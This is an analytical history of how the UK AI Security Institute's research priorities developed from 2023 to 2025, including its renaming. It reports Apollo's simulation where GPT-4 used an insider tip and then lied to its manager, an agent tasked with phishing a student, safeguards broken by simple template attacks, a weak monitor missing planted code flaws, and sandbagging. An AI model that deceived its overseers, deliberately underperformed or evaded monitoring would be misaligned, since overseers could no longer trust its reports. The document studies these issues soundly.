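# How the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda developed, 2023 to 2025

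## The Frontier AI Taskforce and its first experiments, April to November 2023

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests advanced AI systems and studies how to make them safer. In mid-2026 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors. Some AI companies voluntarily let the institute test their models before release, but it has no legal power to compel them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

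The government set up the organisation in spring 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, turned the team into the AI Safety Institute in November, and renamed that the AI Security Institute in February 2025. "The Taskforce" below means the team under either of its first two names.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, though *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023) calls the term contested. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be pushed into doing. It might be a hundred exam questions, or a specialist spending days trying to get dangerous output from a model. *Uplift* is how much an AI system helps a person do a harmful task compared with existing tools such as web search. If a novice with a chatbot gets no further towards a cyber-attack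 than a novice with a search engine, the uplift is zero, even if the chatbot's answers look alarming. *Safeguards* are technical measures that developers add to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests.

### From adoption to safety

Safety research was secondary when ministers announced an initial £100 million for the Taskforce on 24 April 2023. They mainly wanted Britain to build and use *foundation models*, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of data that can be applied to many different tasks. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the money would go into infrastructure for these models and into buying them for public services, with the first public-service pilots starting within six months. Ministers talked about "sovereign" national capability and productivity growth. Michelle Donelan,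 the technology secretary, called the safety and reliability of these systems the greatest capability the country could develop, but her reason was that businesses and the public would then trust AI enough to adopt it.

By 18 June the emphasis had moved to safety. UK ministers said in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that safety research would be a key focus in the months before the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain would host later that year. They also said that AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. The new chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. Because he had invested in some of the companies involved, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

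The government didn't explain the shift in either announcement. The summit was probably a large part of the reason, since it gave a new team a deadline for showing results. Hogarth more or less said so to a House of Lords committee on 12 September, seven weeks before the summit. According to the transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), peers asked how he meant to spend £100 million, and he answered that the spending so far had gone mainly on bringing AI researchers into government. This was very different from the April plan of infrastructure and procurement, although he still listed applying AI to public services among his aims.

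The team was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Ministers told Parliament in the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the name acknowledged the team's role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI. In the same statement, they still gave the team the jobs of strengthening British AI capability and delivering uses of frontier models in the public sector. The remit narrowed only in November, when the Taskforce became the institute and those two jobs stayed behind in DSIT as ordinary policy work.

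### Why a government should do the testing

In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth wrote that without tests from a neutral third party, there was a risk of AI companies "marking their own homework", a phrase he used repeatedly that autumn to make the case for the Taskforce. He told the Lords that over the previous decade, leading researchers had left universities for private companies because they could get the money and computing power to build larger systems there. The knowledge of how to assess those systems, he said, had gone with them. His example was GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. OpenAI had published a document describing its own safety tests and why it thought release was appropriate. Hogarth called that an earnest effort but said the arrangement was not tenable for such consequential technology.

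This is a good argument for independent testing, but not for government testing in particular. A charity or a university could also be independent, and ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. In a letter to the same committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge and could expose private testers to legal trouble. For example, testing whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon requires knowing what useful help would look like, and a state can't share that knowledge with a start-up.

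Donelan's point covers only security topics, though, and the Taskforce began with security. Three of the seven people on its first advisory board came from the national security side of government, among them Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Two more were prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, said that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that a team made up only of AI researchers would struggle to build guardrails. Hogarth pointed to one member from outside both security and AI research, the general practitioner Helen Stokes-Lampard, and promised further appointments. His main defence was that he faced "a sequencing challenge". He said that people working on frontier models had begun to warn about cyber and biological risks, that the harm from ignoring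 them could be large, and that a new organisation that tried to do everything at once would get nothing done.

Another witness, the Cambridge machine learning professor Neil Lawrence, wondered why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence, as similar work was in the United States. The transcript has no direct reply from Hogarth. He said elsewhere that he wanted to bring machine learning researchers and security officials together, and that the researchers were harder to recruit, which suggests how he might have answered.

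### Who joined, and what they worked on

When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD and had three years' experience. Hogarth measured progress by the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which had passed 50 by 7 September. Five days later he told the Lords that this amounted to ten people, and that candidates could earn ten times as much in the private sector. The Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023), which he published on 30 October, gave the total as 150 years.

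The team's total years of experience show how fast the government hired, starting from almost nothing, but they are an odd measure. One professor counts for as much as several recent graduates who may write more of the code, and the total leaves out anything the team has produced.

Yarin Gal joined the Taskforce from Oxford as research director, and David Krueger, who worked on alignment (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend), came from Cambridge to help plan the research programme. In October the Taskforce added Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of very advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in evaluating social harms. The AI Safety Institute announced in its next progress report that Krueger was returning to academia and that it would find other ways of working with Chowdhury. Chowdhury's departure mattered for the agenda because she had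 joined partly to develop the evaluation of societal impacts.

A team of this size could not have built a research programme in the few months before the summit, so it borrowed one. By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations:

| Partner | What it brought, where the Taskforce said |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals (later METR) | Tests of whether AI systems can act and copy themselves autonomously |
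| Redwood Research, RAND | Work alongside ARC Evals on risks just beyond the frontier |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity |
| Apollo Research | Deceptive behaviour and loss of human control |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Social evaluations, through two founders on secondment |
| Center for AI Safety | Links to the wider research community |
| OpenMined | Infrastructure for sharing research access across governments |
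| Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific | Contracts from October 2023 |

IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) described the October contracts as work on how AI can improve human capabilities in specialised fields, which is the question of uplift. Hogarth said the network as a whole had expertise in biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour.

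It seems that the Taskforce picked some partners for topics it had already chosen, and that partners also influenced which topics it covered. Hogarth decided to prioritise national security. But the institute later explained that its initial scope covered risks that were significant and plausible, and for which it or a partner had the capability. On that account, a serious risk that no available organisation knew how to test would have had to wait.

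Access to models came more slowly. Companies had promised it by June, but in late October Hogarth was still writing about working with them to secure it. Not all of the experiments the Taskforce took to the summit needed this access. The cyber study assessed models already in use, and the best-known demonstration used GPT-4, which anyone could pay to use.

### The Bletchley demonstrations

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the Taskforce gave ten-minute demonstrations on four themes: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control, and unpredictable progress. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described the work behind them the following February. It said the purpose was "not to present robust evaluations research" but to give politicians and other non-specialists a picture of the field and where it was going. The results below are best read with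 that purpose in mind, and the strength of the evidence varies a good deal.

One of the misuse projects the team ran before the summit came close to a study of uplift. Experts at Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into stages and each stage into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting data out. They compared how a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, performed on each task with how an expert would, and turned the comparison into a score. The institute concluded that current models might make a novice more capable, or quicker, at a limited number of tasks. Its example, writing a convincing fake persona for a simulated social network, did not involve breaking into a computer.

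Measuring uplift means comparing people who use the model with similar people who don't, and the institute acknowledged that it had no baseline of human performance without an LLM. The scores came from expert judgement. They give a rough idea of which tasks the models were good at, but any estimate of how much further a novice would have got with a model's help is an educated guess.

The institute also compared models with web search. In many cases the two gave users broadly the same information, though the model was sometimes faster. For some purposes a model could coach the user and help fix mistakes, which a search engine can't do. But models were wrong so often that they might leave a novice worse off. The institute gave no figures for these findings. It later measured the difference in biology, in a study described in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December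 2025). Non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering viruses, and those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The most striking trend came from a simpler exercise, in which in-house researchers tested a set of LLMs on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The institute classed this result under misuse, though it is equally relevant to unpredictable progress. The 60% figure is hard to interpret because the institute gave no score for human biologists on the same questions, and answering questions is different from working in a laboratory. The institute argued from the rise that future models would probably be much more capable in such fields. Later results supported this forecast. On a separate set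 of open-ended biology questions, the institute found that models overtook people with PhDs at the beginning of 2024.

The team ran two experiments on bias as part of its work on societal harm. The first repeated earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues on stereotypes in AI-generated images, using the same prompts on newer and more varied models and taking the first 12 images from each. Image quality had improved, but the stereotypes persisted. For the second, a new experiment, researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and had an LLM play a friend who recommends a career, as some existing apps do. They then varied the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. One invented teenager liked French and history. If the parents were affluent, the LLM recommended diplomacy in 93% of cases and work as a historian in only 4%. If they were less affluent,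 diplomacy fell to 13% and historian rose to 74%.

This is arguably the best designed of these experiments. The researchers changed one fact and kept the rest fixed, so they could see what the change did. They chose career advice because it plausibly affects what people earn. But the numbers come from a single profile that the institute picked as an illustration. It did not publish an average across all the profiles, so the size of the general effect is unknown.

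The demonstrations on loss of human control were about *agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human input. ARC Evals showed an agent that had been told to obtain a student volunteer's login details by deception. It made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted an email, but failed at practical steps such as setting up an account to send it from. The institute concluded that agents of the time regularly got stuck and were not convincing enough to fool people. It also reported from the summit work that users could easily get around models' safeguards and that existing methods of overseeing AI agents were insufficient.

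Apollo Research's demonstration got the most attention. Its researchers built a text-only simulation in which GPT-4 managed a share portfolio for a fictional company and reported to a manager. The model had been told that insider trading is illegal. One "employee" then warned it that the company might go bankrupt, and a "colleague" passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. In 70% of runs, the model used the tip to buy shares. When the manager asked whether it had known about the merger, it frequently denied it. In a private notepad that the researchers could read, it had written that it was better not to admit to insider trading.

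Apollo presented this as a real model deceiving its users without being told to. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, was more measured in the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. He said the scenario had been "hard-ish to find" and the behaviour was "more of an accident" than a plot. The institute warned that one example could not show how often such behaviour would happen in real use.

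A later critique, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), goes further. It argues that GPT-4 was continuing a story the researchers had supplied, in which a trader under pressure cheats and covers it up, and that the experiment does not establish that the model formed its own aim to deceive anyone. The paper also points out that the rate of insider trading changed substantially as the wording of the model's instructions varied from permissive to strongly discouraging. The 70% figure therefore applies to one set-up and is a poor guide to how the model behaves in general. Whether the model had its own aim might matter little to a bank considering such an agent, since a false report to a manager does the same damage whatever caused it. But it matters more to the session's theme, loss of human control, because the fear there is of systems that pursue aims nobody gave them.

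## The AI Safety Institute's first priorities, November 2023 to January 2025

### The founding paper

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In the founding paper, DSIT gave it a mission to "minimise surprise" to Britain and humanity from rapid advances in AI. This is an odd aim for a safety body, because an institute could meet it by warning ministers about a dangerous model without making the model safer. But it suited an organisation with no power over companies. DSIT said the institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

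The institute had three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing foundational safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Ministers promised to keep funding the institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money.

DSIT wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope", but it defined safety much more broadly than security. Safety covered almost any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, to one person or to the whole world. Security meant protecting AI systems themselves from attack, such as attempts to steal a model.

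DSIT listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things the institute would test for, and suggested it might build tools to check training data for bias. In a joint statement quoted by Markson (2023) in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, Downing Street and DSIT promised work on "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

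### The test list of February 2024

A team of two dozen researchers could not test for all of this. Hogarth published a shorter list on 5 February 2024 in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), and the AI Safety Institute explained the list four days later.

| Founding paper, November 2023 | Test list, February 2024 |
|---|---|
| **Dual-use capabilities:** cybercrime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, large-scale disinformation, acquiring weapons | **Misuse:** chemical and biological capabilities, cyber-attacks |
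| **Societal impacts:** psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination, effects on democracy and trust | **Societal impacts:** direct effects on users and society, and the tasks people use AI for |
| **System safety and security:** weak safeguards, insecure model weights | **Safeguards:** how well they withstand attempts to get round them |
| **Loss of control:** deceiving operators, self-copying, adapting to human intervention, building stronger AI | **Autonomous systems:** self-copying, persuading or deceiving people, building stronger AI |

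The misuse category narrowed the most. The institute dropped disinformation from the list and moved persuasion to autonomous systems, where the concern was what a model might do by itself. It also stopped listing the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy.

The institute said it had consulted companies and academics and chosen the areas where it could add most value. It gave a fuller account in October 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its main rule was to focus on the risks with the greatest potential for harm. It also favoured subjects where government had special expertise, such as national security, and avoided repeating other people's work. Chemical, biological and cyber risks fit the first two criteria well. Disinformation could also do great harm, and the institute gave no specific reason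 for leaving it out.

The institute chose which models to test mainly by how much computing power had gone into training them and how widely available they would be. Computing power is a reasonable guide to a model's general ability, but a poor guide to how dangerous a small, specialised system is. DSIT had included specialised systems with a high potential for harm in the institute's scope, and the institute acknowledged in October that its approach could miss some risky systems.

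### From bias to beliefs

The Taskforce's experiments on stereotyped images and career advice didn't lead to a larger programme on bias. When the institute described them in February 2024, it said its next societal studies would look at more realistic use of AI and focus particularly on "psychological and epistemic impacts". Epistemic impacts are effects on what people believe and how they come to believe it. By October, the examples it gave were whether AI could manipulate people's beliefs and whether AI advice was safe, and its societal impacts team had also taken on criminal misuse and social destabilisation. The institute also studied whether people want AI to be more human-like. Its published priorities had therefore moved away from bias about a year before ministers excluded it in February 2025.

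The leadership changed at the same time. In a February 2024 report, Hogarth announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead the societal work. He also said that Chowdhury, the social harms specialist, was leaving, partly to focus on other projects. Summerfield may well have steered the team towards questions about belief, but the institute may also have hired a cognitive scientist because it had already decided to study them. The published documents don't show which came first.

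On the technical side, Krueger left and Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind, where he had led an alignment team. Irving was best known for *debate*, a proposed way to supervise AI systems more capable than people by having them argue against each other before a human judge. Four days after he arrived, the institute said it was starting foundational research, including work on new approaches to alignment, explaining how models work, and *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

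### The first published results

On 20 May 2024 the institute published model test results for the first time, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It had tested five models that were already public and identified them only by colour, so readers couldn't tell which company's model had done badly. The tests covered chemistry and biology, cyber-attacks, agents and safeguards. They did not cover societal impacts, the remaining area on the February list.

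The institute wrote more than 600 private, open-ended questions on chemistry and biology. Most of the models did about as well as experts with PhDs or relevant work experience, who had web search and up to an hour per question. Giving expert scores for comparison was a big improvement on the microbiology quiz from the Bletchley period, for which the institute had given no human score. The human baseline was still thin, because only two experts answered the basic biology questions. Another AI model marked the answers. It rarely passed an answer that human markers had failed, but it often disagreed with them about what counted as partly correct.

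The cyber tests used *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system, for instance by breaking encryption. The best models solved more than half of 83 challenges written for secondary school students but made little progress on 12 written for university students. Because these challenges were public, the models might have seen the solutions in training, so the institute wrote ten of its own and got similar results. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%.

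To test agents, the institute sorted tasks by how long they would take a human software engineer. Two models completed 20% to 40% of the tasks that would take less than an hour and none of those that would take more than four hours. They often started a long task with a good plan, then failed to test their work or correct an early mistake.

All four models tested had weak safeguards. Without any attack, most of the models refused most harmful requests, although one complied with up to 28% of the institute's private set. With simple attacks, such as putting the request into a prepared template, every model complied with almost every request at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of answers to harmless questions on similar subjects, so the harmful answers were probably accurate too.

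The evidence on safeguards is the strongest of the four sets, because breaking a safeguard with a simple trick shows that it can be broken. A low score on a task doesn't show that a model is incapable, since the testers may not have found the best way to use it.

The institute ran the tests with Inspect, its own software for giving models tasks and scoring the results. It had released Inspect for free ten days earlier, and the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) presented it as a way for start-ups, academics and other governments to test models consistently. Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in their review *Our First Year* that other governments and some leading developers were using it by November. Inspect may have reached more people than any single test result, since many results remained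 private.

### Agents and the resilience of society

On the day the results came out, Hogarth declared two new interests, the first of which was agents. In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he wrote that many current worries were about models giving criminals sensitive knowledge, like a more advanced and uncensored search engine. A capable agent could also help carry out the crime. The institute's tests had just shown agents failing at any task that would take a person half a day, so Hogarth was preparing for a risk he expected to grow. The institute began building tests that covered a cybercrime from beginning to end, and later offered outside researchers a bounty for new tests and better software for running agents.

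His second interest was whether society could withstand harmful uses of AI. Two days later, at the AI summit in Seoul, Michelle Donelan announced research grants worth up to £8.5 million (UK government, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). UK AISI's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) explained that the institute had so far concentrated on models, but that risk also depended on the systems and infrastructure around them. For example, a model test measures whether an AI system can help attack a power network, while research on *systemic safety* would study how easily the network could be attacked and how to protect it, perhaps with AI.

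The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made a similar point on 17 May, arguing that model evaluations alone can't establish whether AI products are safe for people in real conditions. It also criticised the AI Safety Institute's dependence on companies agreeing to let it test their models, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported. The grants partly addressed the first criticism but not the second.

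Applications for funding opened in October. UK AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* invited work on the use of AI in schools, hospitals and finance, on misinformation and jobs, and on what happens when many agents interact. Misinformation had dropped off the institute's test list but now returned as a subject for outside researchers. The first phase offered £4 million for about 20 projects, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. This was much less than the Taskforce's initial £100 million, and testing models remained the institute's main work.

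### Testing models before release

Companies had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their next models before release, and Hogarth reported in February 2024 that this testing had begun. On 1 April, Britain and the United States agreed to develop a shared approach and run at least one joint test on a public model (UK government, *Collaboration on the safety of AI*, 2024). By the end of the year, they had jointly tested two models before release.

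It is less clear how deep the institute's access went. In June it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that the access must have been shallow, since Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned deeper access. That is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable, because testers who can't turn off a model's refusals may miss abilities that determined users later find.

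The first joint test was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, which NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* described. NIST is the American standards agency that housed the US institute. The second was of OpenAI's o1 in December, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The British institute's results were as follows:

| Task | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
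|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On these figures, o1 looks no better than earlier models, and much worse on software engineering. But the version the institutes tested had trouble using software tools, and NIST warned that a version with better tool use might score higher.

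In the second test, the institutes compared o1 with the same four models they had tested in the first. Between the two reports, the best score among those four rose from 36% to 46% on cyber tasks and from 47% to 58% on general reasoning. The institutes may have found better ways to run the models, or the tasks may have changed. Either way, the testing set-up seems to have mattered about as much as the choice of model, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

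The British institute also withheld its biology results from both reports, so outsiders couldn't check its work in one of the areas it considered most dangerous. Secrecy makes sense, though, for work that could help someone build a weapon.

Time was also short. In October the institute described a pilot system that began with automated tests lasting a few days. A worrying result would lead to one or two weeks of more careful testing and then, if necessary, several weeks of testing with outside experts and human volunteers. The institute didn't yet know how often the quick tests would miss something the slower ones would catch. By November it had evaluated 16 models.

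### From measuring danger to arguing for safety

In August 2024 the institute started work on *safety cases*, an idea it took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a specified setting. Its *Safety cases at AISI* explained why evaluations would not be enough. A test showing that a model is too weak to escape human control is good evidence that it is safe. Once models are strong enough to escape, developers need another reason to believe they are safe.

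The institute said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for such models, because researchers disagreed about basic questions, including whether a capable model would try to undermine its safeguards. It planned to sketch safety cases to show which evidence was missing. One of its partners, Redwood Research, had tested a possible safety method in a demonstration for the Bletchley summit. A weaker model checked a stronger one's code for deliberately planted flaws and missed them about half the time.

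The first template, UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, came out in November and set out three steps. A developer first lists the ways a model could increase cyber risk, such as helping a novice find a weakness in critical infrastructure. It then chooses safe test tasks to represent each danger, starting with the easiest, since a model that fails these will probably fail harder ones. Finally, it runs the tests and explains why the results are trustworthy.

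This mostly spelled out the reasoning behind the institute's existing tests, but it also showed where that reasoning would fail. As a model nears a dangerous level of ability, it matters more whether the test tasks match the danger and whether the model is *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The institute was therefore also working on safety cases that relied on safeguards and others that assumed the model might be working against its developers. UK AISI's *Academic Engagement* called for academic partners and named safety cases as a priority, alongside safeguards and the science of evaluations. The institute's existing collaborations included projects on reducing deception by models and removing dangerous knowledge from them.

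### The change of government

Labour took office in July 2024. In the King's Speech on 17 July, which sets out a government's planned laws, it promised requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) noted that the speech proposed no specific law. Nine days later, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024) that the legislation would give the institute a statutory footing and a permanent remit, and that he would consult on the proposals shortly.

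The election had little visible effect on the research. The institute's priorities in October were close to those of February, and Labour went ahead with the Conservatives' grants programme. But Labour described the work differently. Donelan had presented the grants in May as a way to help society adapt to AI, while the October announcement tied them to economic growth and public trust. Kyle's July statement also opened with growth, and was mainly about a plan to spread the use of AI, similar to what ministers had wanted from the Taskforce in April 2023.

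The institute had also reworded its mission by the autumn. It now aimed to give governments "an empirical understanding" of the safety of advanced AI, and no longer mentioned surprise or humanity. Ilott and Leung called the promised legislation critical to the institute's power and independence. Two years later, the institute still had no legal power to make companies hand over their models.

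## The change of name in February 2025 and what it changed

### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris. He did not give it the legal footing he had promised the previous July. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

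The institute would also get a criminal misuse team, working with the Home office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's tasks was to find ways to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that reports of such images found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year.

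The government also promised closer work with the security services. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, would help assess whether frontier models could assist with science with both peaceful and military uses. The institute would also work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. How much of this was new is hard to tell, because ministers described the defence partnership sometimes as a plan and sometimes as already under way.

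Kyle had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open (free for anyone to download) or closed. The founding paper had already covered open models, so the new part was the emphasis on a model's country of origin. Earlier in the speech he had mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as an example of sudden progress. He said Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them in public.

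Most of the argument that followed was about one sentence, in which the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The founding paper's list of evaluation priorities had included bias, but neither that list nor the 2024 test list had included freedom of speech.

### The official reasons

Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name better described the institute's focus and matched what the public expected of such a body, though he cited no survey for the claim about the public. He added that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months.

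In Munich he had given a different reason for leaving bias out. He said the institute's staff were scientists, "not politicians", and that it was not for them to decide what counts as bias or discrimination. This argument has some merit, since people disagree about what fair treatment requires. But the Taskforce's researchers had measured how a model's career advice changed with the parents' jobs, and they didn't need a political theory of fairness to do it. Deciding how much risk of a biological attack is acceptable is also a political judgement, and nobody suggested that the institute should therefore stop measuring biological risk.

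Kyle told Onwurah that his department would deal with bias through two other programmes. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination. The second programme covered *AI assurance*, which he described as making sure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. He did not mention testing frontier models for bias under either programme.

Kyle's wording was softer in a written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He said that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" these subjects, which would leave room for a little work on them, and that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

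### The objections

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to what the government was leaving out. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, called fast action on criminal misuse laudable and accepted that every government must deal with threats to national security. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes at length his complaint that ministers had promised to tackle a wide range of harms through the AI Safety Institute and now had no clear plan for them. He mentioned AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment, and was "deeply concerned" about the exclusion of bias.

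Birtwistle supported this with the International AI Safety Report, a research review led by Yoshua Bengio, which found that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and cause discrimination. In Munich, Kyle cited the same report's warning that risks might come from AI models themselves. Birtwistle also pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such risks could turn the public against the technology (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, The Independent). This warning is probably his best argument against Kyle in particular, because Kyle's own case for the institute was that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it.

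The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, was worried about the security work itself. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, took the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of frontier AI. She argued that this could weaken national security, since attackers can exploit flaws in the models and extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these dangers, but feared that superficial testing would clear military systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators kept apart from partnerships with industry.

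The government had not said that the institute would approve military systems, and the institute had always refused to declare any system safe. But Khlaaf's point about independence is harder to answer. The institute could test unreleased models only if companies agreed, and on the day it was renamed, the government announced a deal to explore using Anthropic's AI model Claude in public services. A separate government unit had arranged the deal, but the government now hoped to benefit from the products of a company whose models it was testing.

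Others complained that the institute still focused too much on risk. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), a statement published by ITIF, the Center for Data Innovation wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI.

### Was it about Washington?

Several commentators thought that Britain was following the new American administration. Axios (2025) reported the renaming a day early and presented it alongside a speech at the Paris summit in which the US vice-president, JD Vance, had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Meyer wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Fortune, 2025) that the change appeared to be part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Trump. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) made a similar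 argument in November.

This is their inference. Kyle did not mention relations with Washington as a reason in his speech, letter or written statement. The timing does fit, since Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration that week, and in June the United States took "safety" out of the name of its own institute. The British government said it refused because the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global AI governance and did not deal with harder questions about security.

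Other facts fit less well with the idea that the new name was a response to the Trump administration. Some American lawmakers had wanted to drop the word "safety" before Trump returned to office, and a bipartisan bill to set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" passed a congressional committee in 2024. Kyle also differed from Vance on substance, telling the Munich audience that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". If American politics did influence the decision, it may have affected the name and the timing more than the research.

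### What changed besides the name

By 2025 ministers were using "security" in a new sense, to cover national security and crime. The founding paper had counted these as safety, so the name could change while much of the work stayed the same.

The choice of word could still affect what the institute studies later. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) observed that safety is about preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an opponent, and warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". This idea of security covers a criminal using a chatbot or an AI system that works against its developers, but not a model that gives poorer teenagers different career advice, because no opponent is involved.

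Hogarth defended the change by saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". This is a fair description of its emphasis, but the Taskforce also ran experiments on bias, so the scope of its work was wider than security.

The critics overstated the change. Bias had been off the test list for a year, and the institute's list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, shows no new study of bias between the February 2024 account of those experiments and the renaming, so there was probably little work on bias left to stop.

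Before February 2025, the Institute had left bias off its list of subjects but had not ruled it out. In February 2024 it had said that it was surveying risks outside its initial agenda and would in time build the capacity to work on them, so bias could have returned that way. After the Munich announcement, it could return only if a minister changed the policy.

The institute continued to watch societal risks after the change of name. Meyer went further than Birtwistle and wrote that it had stopped doing so entirely, which was a reasonable guess from the announcement but wrong. On 3 April 2025, UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* named the 20 winners of the institute's systemic safety grants, chosen from more than 300 applications. One project, at the Alan Turing Institute, would study how AI-made disinformation could worsen public disorder after a security incident. Others dealt with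 training for union workers, the use of AI in courts, and privacy risks of AI in wearable devices. None of the project titles mentioned bias.

These grants are imperfect evidence, because the institute had opened the competition four months before the renaming and may have been finishing what it had started. A new fund in March is better evidence. One of its four subjects was *societal resilience*, meaning how well society can withstand harm from AI.

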